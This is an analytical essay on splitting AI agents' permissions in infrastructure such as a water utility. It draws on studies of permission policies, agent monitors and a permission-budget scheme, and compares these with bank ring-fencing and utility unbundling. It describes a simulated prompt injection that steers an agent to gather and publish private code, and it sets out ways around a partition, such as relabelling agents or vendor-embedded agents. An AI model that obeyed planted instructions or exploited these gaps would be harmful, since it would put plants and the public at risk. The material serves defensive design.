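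Standing rules could reduce the burden. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But when Yan included the time spent writing them, the average total fell only from 142 seconds to 129, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who wrote rules also blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for those who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and they approved most of what the assistant asked for. A partition saves approval time only where it allows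 or blocks requests in advance. If the water company sends every cross-boundary request to an engineer, it keeps most of the approval work.

### Faults that show only from both sides

Suppose a contractor fits a new bearing to pump 3 and records it in a ticket, and two days later the vibration rises. Anyone who saw both the ticket and the vibration would suspect the bearing, but the pump agent sees only the vibration.

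The ticket agent also reads exported sensor records, an arrangement NSA guidance supports, so it can connect the bearing with the vibration. If the export runs hourly, the agent may make that connection an hour late. The pump agent still has no record of the new bearing, and may keep running the pump hard until an engineer acts on the ticket agent's advice.

Results from Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software give a rough idea of how missing evidence could affect a diagnostic agent. The software caught 69 of 80 violations that were visible only across several steps when it had a complete record of an agent's steps, but 51 when the record was partial. With the partial record, it also blocked more legitimate actions because it could not judge them, and the share of legitimate tasks the agent finished fell from 83% to 77%. The size of the effect may be very different in a plant, since detecting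 worn bearings is unlike detecting forbidden file transfers. But a diagnostic agent with half the evidence could likewise miss real faults and stop healthy pumps.

### Keeping the permissions up to date

Staff must decide which side of the boundary each tool belongs on, and decide again when a supplier adds a function. Language models can do some of this work. For the experiment with labelled tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted labels for 3,264 tools, classifying each as read, write or administer. An independent rater agreed with the final label for 82% of a sample of 150. In most disagreements, the rater thought the tool was more powerful than its label suggested. Yan's automatic labeller failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

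These error rates are acceptable for a first draft. But when pumps are involved, one mislabelled tool could reopen the route the company meant to close, so an engineer would have to check every label. This would probably take weeks each year at a company with a few dozen tools. It would take much longer at a large utility whose tools come from many suppliers.

### Elastic least privilege

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, three of the four researchers who tested the labels, propose a middle way between broad and narrow permissions. They cite one vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, which suggests that most companies grant far more access than is needed. They also cite another vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, so asking a person each time may not be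 much of a check.

Under their scheme, an agent starts with a little access and can ask for more as the task requires, within limits that its owner sets. Each extra permission eventually expires, and until then it uses up units every minute from an allowance that slowly refills. If the allowance runs out, the agent loses all its extra access. A person must approve any request that exceeds the remaining allowance. The scheme also forbids certain combinations of permissions, however many units the agent has left.

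The cost per minute is

*s* × Σ(*h* × *w*),

where the sum covers every extra permission the agent holds. The power of a permission, *w*, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a system. The multiplier *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If the agent already has a share φ of that combination, then *s* = 1/(1 − φ).

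In the paper's example, the ceiling forbids an agent to combine all three of untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out. A coding agent that has read comments from the public already has one of the three, so *s* = 1.5. Reading public code to find a fault uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change that code would give the agent two of the three and raise *s* to 3, so it would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six, and then gives up both permissions, it uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. Asking for both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would use 240.

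The researchers also simulate an attack, in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The ceiling blocks publication. The budget runs out after the agent has gained access to eight private collections of code, each for between 11 and 18 minutes. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the scheme, which they have not yet tested on a working agent.

Their three-part ceiling would not be enough for the water company, because it would let an agent read tickets from outsiders and change pump speeds as long as the agent never handled sensitive data. The company would need a stricter ceiling that forbids combining outsiders' text with pump control. That ceiling would be a partition, though access could still grow and shrink on either side. The scheme also treats an agent that has read a ticket as exposed to it until the company discards the agent's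 memory, which closes a gap left by permissions that merely expire.

A budget that is too small stops the agent from doing its job, while one that is too large hardly restrains it. The choice is harder when a main bursts, because the pump agent might need to make a dozen changes in a few minutes. Each repeated request would use more of the budget than the last, much as it would during an attack. If the budget ran out, the agent would lose its extra access halfway through the emergency. The company could avoid this by putting emergency controls in the baseline, but then the agent would always hold some of its most dangerous permissions.

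A hijacked agent could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. A budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but an agent can open the wrong valve in a second. Parkinson and colleagues accept that irreversible actions should be forbidden or require approval each time.

### Defenders who want agents inside the plant

The case against separation is strongest in security. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in industrial equipment, and defenders want agents that can find and fix them first. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition on 17 November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration, and one of its three themes is enabling AI defences in operational technology (OT). It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. The coalition is an industry group whose founders,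 including Claroty, Honeywell and Tenable, sell security products for industrial systems. Its members would profit from many of the defences it recommends, though they know the equipment well.

IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that more than 100 technology, security and financial companies also called for giving infrastructure operators wider access to defensive AI models.

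Agents could be especially useful for protecting rare equipment. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint gives the example of a system with only 12 copies in the world. Developing protection for so few customers has seldom been worthwhile, but an agent could tailor it to those 12. Rarity also used to protect such systems, because attackers needed a long time to learn how they worked. Wieczorek says that now takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model.

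A partition could slow the defenders. Suppose an intruder sends a phishing email, steals an engineer's password and uses it to reach a pump controller. One defensive agent with access to everything could connect the three events, close the account and isolate the controller. Two agents on either side of a boundary would each see only part of the attack. The partition would not restrict the intruder's agent. In Booz Allen's laboratory, an AI attacker took 16 minutes to get from the outer perimeter to the control zone, so a delay of a few minutes could decide the outcome.

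Most defensive work needs less access than this. An agent can look for flaws in a copy of a controller's software without any connection to the plant. Another agent can work inside the OT network and isolate controllers, as long as it reads no email and holds no office credentials. The office side could send it a fixed alarm signal when someone steals a password. This arrangement would be slower than a single agent and would lose some detail, but it would avoid creating one agent with power over both sides, which would be an attractive target for intruders.

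Fixing flaws is also slow for reasons that have little to do with permissions. The specialists Alspach interviewed want plant staff to have a central role in decisions about AI, because interrupting a physical process has consequences. If only one pump supplies a district, the utility can't take it out of service for an update, even if an agent wrote the fix quickly.

John Strand, who owns a security company, says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that operators can't isolate some old systems from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. These operators could still give their agents separate credentials, but that would be only the weakest form of structural separation.

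An operator that can run its plant by hand can also defend itself by disconnecting the computers and taking its time, but few can operate manually for long. According to The IT Nerd, the coalition cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. That figure is based on respondents' beliefs rather than a drill. "Fully" is also a demanding standard, so a utility that could supply most of its customers by hand for a week might not count.

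Supporters of defensive agents can argue that the other 85% need to stop an intruder without disconnecting, which calls for speed. But those operators also have the most to lose if their agents fail, and a defensive agent may fail at the same time as the others if it runs on the same model. Manual operation protects better against shared faults because a person turning a valve does not depend on that model, but the skill for it is already declining. CyberScoop reports that many power and water operators are losing experienced staff to retirement. A partition in which agents send recommendations to an engineer would keep some staff practiced, but it would also cause the delays described above.

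### An illustrative break-even test

A company can combine these losses with the expected benefit in one test. It should separate its agents if

*p* × *L* × *c* > *K* + *V* × *f*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Yearly chance of a failure that would spread across the systems if there were no boundary | 2% |
| *L* | Loss if it spreads | £50 million |
| *c* | Containment: the share of such failures that the boundary would stop | 60% or 40% |
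| *K* | Yearly cost of running the partition, mostly staff time | £0.2 million |
| *V* | Yearly value of the agents' work without a partition | £3 million |
| *f* | Share of that value lost to refusals, delays and missed diagnoses | 10% |

The right-hand side is £0.2 million + £3 million × 10% = £0.5 million a year. With 60% containment, the partition prevents an average of 2% × £50 million × 60% = £0.6 million of harm a year, so it pays. At 40% it prevents £0.4 million and doesn't pay. It breaks even at 50%.

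The result depends heavily on *f*. The next table keeps the other values and shows how much containment the company would need.

| Share of value lost (*f*) | Yearly cost | Containment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0.20 million | 20% |
| 4% | £0.32 million | 32% |
| 10% | £0.50 million | 50% |
| 23% | £0.89 million | 89% |
| 30% | £1.10 million | It can't pay |

The 4% row matches the work lost in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The 23% row assumes that the company loses every task from which Noyan's full system withheld a permission, and that all tasks are equally valuable. A well-designed partition should come closer to 4%, because few tasks need access to both sides and staff can help complete some of those. But tasks that need both sides may be worth more than average, since working across functions is much of the reason for buying an agent.

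The earlier estimates of containment are above the 50% mark where most failures spread through the company's own agents (66%) and below it where few do (24%). A company in the second case probably gets less value from its agents, so *V* would be lower. Even so, running the partition would cost £0.2 million, which is most of the £0.24 million benefit.

The chance of a failure is harder to estimate than any of the costs. A 2% yearly chance means an average of one event in 50 years, and no operator has used agents for long enough to tell 2% from 1%. At 1%, the partition would have to stop every such failure to break even. Better manual fallback would make the company safer but weaken the financial case for the partition. If it cut the loss from £50 million to £30 million, the partition would have to stop 83% of failures to break even at a 2% yearly chance, up from 50%.

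Whether the partition is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the water company would bear only half of the £50 million loss, and its customers and neighbours the rest. With containment of 60%, the partition would save the company £0.3 million a year and cost it £0.5 million. The company would turn it down, even though the public as a whole would be £0.1 million a year better off.

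## How activity moves around a boundary

The third premise of the case for separation is that the boundary would last. A boundary may be worth having in its first year but not in its tenth. In the water company's first calculation, exceptions that removed half of the protection also halved the boundary's value. Banks and utilities have had decades to get around their own boundaries, sometimes with the government's help.

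| | What happens | Effect on the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful adjustment | A firm gives up the activity that the rule targets | Falls | A UK bank sells its trading business and no longer has to ring-fence |
| Regulatory arbitrage | A firm rearranges the activity so that the rule no longer applies | Stays much the same | A US broker offers an account that works like a bank deposit |
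| Deliberate loosening | The state changes the rule | May rise, but openly | The UK lets ring-fenced banks do some business that it used to forbid |

The UK example of adjustment involves an exemption for banks that do little trading. According to HM Treasury, a retail-focused bank qualifies if its trading assets are below 10% of its tier 1 capital, the strongest kind, unless it belongs to a global systemically important group. A bank that reduces its trading to qualify has removed the danger that the ring-fence was meant to contain.

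In 1977 the broker Merrill Lynch launched an account that let customers write cheques against a money-market fund, which invests in short-term debt. The fund could pay more interest than the law allowed banks to pay, but it had no deposit insurance. In September 2008 another money-market fund lost money on Lehman Brothers' debt, investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and the US Treasury guaranteed them. The activity had moved outside the banking rules, but the public still carried the risk of a run.

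### How Glass-Steagall wore away

The US Banking Act of 1933, known as Glass-Steagall, barred most banks from belonging to the same group as a firm "engaged principally" in underwriting or dealing in securities. Congress did not define "principally", and the Federal Reserve later used that word to gradually loosen the restriction.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1987 | The Federal Reserve lets a bank's sister company earn up to 5% of its revenue from securities business that the bank itself may not do |
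| 1989 | It raises the limit to 10% |
| 1996 | It raises the limit to 25% |
| 1998 | Citicorp merges with Travelers, an insurer that owns an investment bank, relying on a temporary grace period |
| 1999 | Congress repeals the ban on such groups |

The limit was a share of total revenue, so a group could also raise it by moving permitted business into the sister company. Under a 10% limit, a company that earned $900 million from trading government bonds, which banks were allowed to do, could earn up to $100 million from restricted securities. Moving in another $900 million of bond revenue doubled the allowance to $200 million.

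The boundary held for 54 years before the first of these steps, which would be long enough for a rule about software. But repeal came only 12 years after the 5% exception, and the largest banks were already operating on both sides of the boundary when Congress voted.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking the Banking-Commerce Divide* treats this history as a reason to abandon structural rules, including the related US separation of banks from commercial companies. It argues that capital requirements, stress tests and limits on dealings between affiliates can now address harmful conduct directly. It also points out that technology firms offer bank-like services while chartered banks remain bound by the old categories. The centre advocates lighter structural regulation, but its last point is fair, because a boundary that binds only some firms in a market encourages customers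 to move to the others. The case for conduct rules is weaker where supervisors can't see the conduct in time, and an AI agent can act within seconds.

### Exceptions to the UK's ring-fence

The UK made its best-known exception to its ring-fencing rules in an emergency. On 13 March 2023, when HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the failed UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank, the Treasury changed the law so that HSBC could fund its new subsidiary on easier terms than it would offer an unrelated company. HSBC provided more than £2 billion within days.

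A bank bought in this way normally has four years before ring-fencing applies to it. A second order, in June 2023, replaced the four years with an exemption that has no end date. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Amendments of the Law* (2023) sets out three conditions:

- SVB UK's core deposits, mostly from households and small businesses, must stay below the threshold at which ring-fencing starts.
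- HSBC may not move its own business into SVB UK, apart from "permitted business".
- SVB UK may not take on new business unless it is also "permitted", which means similar or closely related to what SVB UK did when HSBC bought it.

These terms are fairly tight, but the first condition is tied to the general threshold rather than a fixed sum, so the ceiling appears to have risen with it from £25 billion to £35 billion in 2025. The Treasury held no consultation because of the urgency, and its memorandum lists monitoring and review as "not applicable".

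Hansard's *Draft Amendments of the Law (Resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited)* (2023) records the debate in a House of Commons committee. Peter Grant, of the Scottish National Party, called the order a "proportionate weakening" of consumer protection and accepted the need for an exemption, but asked why it had to be permanent when SVB UK was profitable. Andrew Griffith, the minister, replied that the exemption had been a precondition of the sale and that a long-term one would keep money flowing to small firms on a commercial basis. His answer explains why the government agreed to the exemption in March 2023, but it is a weaker reason for never reviewing it.

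The February 2025 rise in the threshold was smaller in real terms than in cash terms. UK consumer prices had risen by about 36% since the £25 billion figure became law in 2014, so inflation alone would have raised the threshold to £34 billion. The government will now review the figure every three years, starting in 2028.

### The 2026 reforms

The reforms that the government proposed in 2026 go further, because they let ring-fenced banks do things that the regime was designed to stop. The main one is the New Growth Allowance. It would permit otherwise forbidden business worth up to 10% of a bank's credit-risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. If *A* is the business done under the allowance and *B* is everything else, and all of it carries credit risk, the limit is

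*A* ≤ 10% × (*A* + *B*), which gives *A* ≤ *B* / 9.

A bank with £90 billion of ordinary risk-weighted assets could add £10 billion. As with the American revenue limit, the allowance grows as the bank does more ordinary business.

HM Treasury proposes to measure both sides of this calculation as an average over 36 months, so that a short-term change in a bank's assets does not shrink its allowance. The averaging might also permit a large temporary breach. A bank that used none of its allowance for nine quarters could hold £40 billion for the next three, and its average would still be £10 billion. Separate caps on market risk would limit some kinds of business, but a second cap, on the amount held at any one time, would prevent such a breach more simply.

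The government says the allowance could unlock up to £80 billion of financing for British businesses. It argues that a growing company that needs a more complex product currently has to leave the ring-fenced bank and may pay more to borrow elsewhere. The £80 billion is best read as a ceiling, because ring-fenced banks have made limited use of an existing exemption for investing in small companies, and all of them are within its cap.

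Other proposals would let ring-fenced banks sell more kinds of derivatives and lend to more kinds of funds. They could still use derivatives only for customers or to manage their own risks, and could not offer any based on cryptoassets.

*PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, describes the plan to let banks share more services across the fence as the most operationally significant reform since the regime took effect. The Prudential Regulation Authority says the current rules prevent, for example, junior lawyers from working for both sides of a group. Under the general rules that would remain, a group company that provides critical services must have access to enough cash to cover at least two months of its overheads, and its contracts must survive a failure elsewhere in the group. Warwick Business School's *Ringing the changes* still lists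 sharing operational resources as one of two dangers in the reforms.

The government presents the reforms as a correction. In its press release, *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses*, HM Treasury promises to remove duplication while leaving the key protections unchanged. The strongest evidence for this view is that the government refused the banks' most dangerous request, which was to share funding across the fence without holding capital against it. Banks using the allowance would also have to publish how they use it, broken down by sector.

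The other reading is that the ring-fence is gradually eroding, as Glass-Steagall did. In February 2025 the government let ring-fenced banks have exposures of up to £100,000 to financial institutions otherwise off limits, so that they would not have to report tiny breaches. Little more than a year later it proposed to fold that exception into an allowance worth billions. It also plans to move detailed limits from legislation into the regulator's rules, which officials can change or waive more easily, although Parliament would have to approve the transfer.

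The pressure for more is considerable. UK Finance's *Response to HMT’s consultation on near-term reforms to the ring-fencing regime* (2023) reports that a significant majority of the industry body's members wanted the rules removed. Kleinman's *Is Reeves about to rip up ring-fencing?* reports that the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK later asked the Chancellor to abolish the regime. In July 2026 the Conservative opposition told the House of Lords that ring-fencing was no longer fit for purpose (speech in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)), and Financial Institutions News (2026) reports a "lively debate" on an amendment to repeal it. But Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that removal would have a "negative effect on UK lending", according to City AM's *Ring-fencing row puts Reeves in midst of Bank of England and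 City*.

Each reading is right about some parts. The threshold has barely moved in real terms, and the shared-services plan replaces one set of protections with another that may work nearly as well. The allowance is harder to call a correction, because the forbidden activities have not become safer and the government is permitting them mainly to promote growth. With a 10% limit and public reporting, the allowance probably leaves most of the fence's protection in place. The American limit was also once 10%, so the next proposal to raise the figure will be a better test of whether the fence is eroding.

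### How a network owner favours its own retailer

Utilities can get around a boundary if the same shareholders still own both sides. Suppose a group owns a local electricity network and a retailer, and raises the network charge by €30 per customer. Its own retailer and a rival both pay the extra €30, but its own retailer's payment stays in the group. The group can therefore keep its retail price low until the rival gives up, as long as the regulator allows the higher charge.

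*Unbundling, Regulation and Pricing* (Heim, Krieger and Liebensteiner, 2018) measured how legal separation affects network charges. German law required integrated utilities with more than 100,000 customers to put their networks in a separate legal entity, and companies did so in different years. The study compared charges from 2005 to 2014 at companies that separated and companies that did not. Separation lowered charges by about 5% while the regulator based each network's permitted revenue on its costs, and by 9% after 2009, when the regulator began to set that revenue partly by comparing each network's efficiency with others'.

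An earlier study of German networks found no significant effect, but it used data from a single month and could not separate the rule's effect from other differences between companies. Heim and colleagues tracked the same companies over time, and their result held up in several checks, including tests for an effect where there should have been none. This result is good evidence that integrated owners had been charging more than they needed to.

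It does not show that networks stopped favouring their affiliates. Under legal unbundling the parent still profits from both companies, and Heim and colleagues accept that the incentive to overcharge may persist. A network can also help its affiliate without changing its prices, for instance by connecting a rival's customers more slowly. Since 2009, EU law has prohibited larger networks from using branding that customers could confuse with the group's retail brand.

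The size threshold exempted most companies. Of about 880 local networks in Germany in 2015, only 45 or so were large enough for the rule to apply, and few of the others separated voluntarily. Those 45 served far more customers each than the rest, so the rule covered a much larger share of households than of companies.

### Five routes around a partition of agents

No government yet requires operators to partition their agents' permissions, so there is no record of anyone avoiding such a rule. The evidence comes instead from related rules and from how people already use AI.

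| Route | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an agent "automation" | Legal definitions of AI leave out software that only follows rules written by people | Operators would use the gap to avoid a partition |
| Agents inside vendors' products | Suppliers build AI models into industrial equipment | Some of these products would connect both sides of a boundary |
| Staff using unapproved tools | Common in office work | Control-room staff would do the same |
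| People relaying output unread | Lawyers have done it, and volunteers approve many bad requests | Engineers under time pressure would do it too |
| Operators below a size threshold | Thresholds exempt most German networks from unbundling | Exempt operators would run riskier agents |

Relabelling is the easiest way around a boundary. The water company could remove the chat window from its original agent and rename the agent "adaptive pump scheduling", while the software kept reading tickets and choosing pump speeds. Systems designed in good faith will also be hard to classify, because a fixed program that carries out an agent's proposals may restrict the agent substantially, slightly or not at all.

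The UK Treasury faced a similar problem of definition in its 2026 reforms. It considered letting ring-fenced banks lend to any financial firm that deals only on behalf of clients. It decided against this because many such firms briefly hold a trade themselves while passing it on, and because each bank would have had to check what its counterparties really did.

A vendor's agent is harder to notice. Suppose the water company buys a new pump controller, and the maker's cloud service includes an agent that reads fault reports from all its customers and adjusts their pumps. The company's list of its own agents would not include this one, because it uses the vendor's maintenance account. Attackers have exploited vendor access before. In 2013, criminals used credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into the network of Target, an American retailer, and eventually its payment terminals.

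Staff may also bring in their own AI tools. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they did this. The survey covered office workers, and Microsoft sells employers an approved alternative, so the figure is weak evidence about control rooms. But a partition could make the practice more common. An engineer who can no longer ask one agent about both the tickets and the live pump readings might photograph the control screen and ask a chatbot on a phone.

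That engineer also links the two sides. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and nobody had checked. Volunteers in the experiment on approval prompts also let many forbidden requests through.

The effect on a partition can be large. In the earlier example, an engineer who caught 90% of bad work orders kept the office agent's average reach to 2.2 of the company's four systems. If she reads only half of them, she catches 45%, and the average reach becomes

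2 + 2 × 55% = 3.1 systems.

The permissions would look exactly as they did before, and an inspector who checked only credentials would find nothing to report.

Size thresholds matter because small operators are often the least protected. A 2018 US federal law requires only water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and most American systems are smaller. Exempting small utilities is reasonable if each can harm only a few people, but it makes less sense if 200 of them buy the same agent, since a single fault could then affect them all.

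### Binding rules that already apply

Most official advice on agents in infrastructure is voluntary. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, argues in HSToday that the US government should replace it with mandatory minimum standards. Her list includes a way for people to override important decisions, logs of everything an agent does, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent. The isolation requirement could amount to a partition, depending on how regulators wrote it. Some binding rules already cover part of this area.

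| Rule | What it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | AI used as a safety component in running water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure | Systems with no safety function, and payments |
| US grid security standards | Computers whose failure or misuse could disturb the main power grid within 15 minutes | Most local distribution, slower planning systems, and other sectors |

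The EU has postponed its high-risk duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Suppliers will then have to manage risks, keep logs, secure the systems against attack and design them so that people can oversee them. Operators will have to assign competent staff to oversee them. These duties do not prevent one agent from holding credentials for both an office network and a plant.

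The phrase "safety component" is open to interpretation. The Act defines it to include any component whose malfunction endangers people or property, which could well cover an agent that runs pumps. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. An operator could argue that an agent that only chooses the cheapest pump speeds is not a safety component. The ticket agent almost certainly isn't one, even if its work orders guide how the pumps are run. The recital also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so a defensive agent with wide access might not count either.

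Operators may also be able to avoid some duties by installing systems early. Most systems already in use when the duties begin will become subject to them only if their design changes significantly. An operator that installs an agent in November 2027 may therefore face lighter duties than one that waits until January. How much this matters will depend on whether regulators count a new underlying model as a significant change.

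The North American Electric Reliability Corporation develops the US grid standards, and companies that violate them can be fined more than $1 million a day. The standards don't mention agents, which helps in one respect, because relabeling software doesn't exempt it. For the more important control systems, they require a defined electronic perimeter with controlled entry points. This is a structural rule about networks, and it also applies to an agent inside the perimeter.

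Their definitions were written for people and machines, though, and an agent resembles both. The standards require extra protection, including multi-factor authentication, for "interactive remote access", which they define as access by a person, as opposed to routine communication between systems. An agent that logs in and explores like an engineer might fit neither category. The 15-minute test also leaves out slower harm. An agent that schedules next week's repairs could take the wrong line out of service even if it could never disturb the grid within 15 minutes.

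Britain's water companies are outside both regimes. Regulations from 2018 give companies that supply 200,000 people or more general duties to secure their networks, but do not specify how to divide an agent's access.

### Making a boundary harder to avoid

Suppliers could avoid a rule about "AI agents" by relabelling their software, so the definition should depend on what the software can do. The water company could apply its partition to any software that takes in text from outsiders and can also influence a pump. This would also cover some ordinary programs, but the company could exempt those that pass on only fixed fields, such as a pump number and a date, which leave no room for hidden instructions.

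Enforcing the rule at the equipment also helps. If the pump controller accepts commands only from one listed source, it blocks both a vendor's cloud agent and an employee's unapproved tool, even if nobody knew they existed. The company would still need contracts that require vendors to disclose any model in their products and let the operator switch it off. Neither measure stops an engineer from typing in a chatbot's advice. Engineers would be less tempted to do this if they could ask the ticket agent, which already reads a copy of the pump data.

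For small operators, a simpler rule may work better than an exemption. A village utility could comply by allowing no remote commands, which takes little staff time to check. Regulators could also apply size thresholds to the vendor, counting everyone served by the utilities that use its agent.

Every boundary will need some exceptions, and how long they last matters as much as how often managers grant them. On average,

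open exceptions = exceptions granted per year × years each one lasts.

If a company grants four exceptions a year and never closes any, it will have 20 open routes across the boundary after five years. If each exception expires after three months, it will have one open at a time on average. The SVB UK exemption had sensible conditions but no expiry date. An agent's exception should have both, and renewal should require consent from someone outside the team that wants it. A cap on the number of exceptions open at once would stop managers from renewing them all by habit. The cap should apply every day, not as an average over three years.

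In the German networks, the same legal separation lowered charges by nearly twice as much once the regulator also rewarded efficiency, perhaps because owners then had less to gain from high costs. A water company that judges its managers only on energy bills and staff numbers gives them a reason to reconnect the tickets and the pumps. It could offset this by charging the expected cost of each exception to the budget of the manager who asks for it. With the earlier invented figures, an exception that raised the yearly chance of a £50 million failure by a tenth of a percentage point would take £50,000 a year from that manager's budget.
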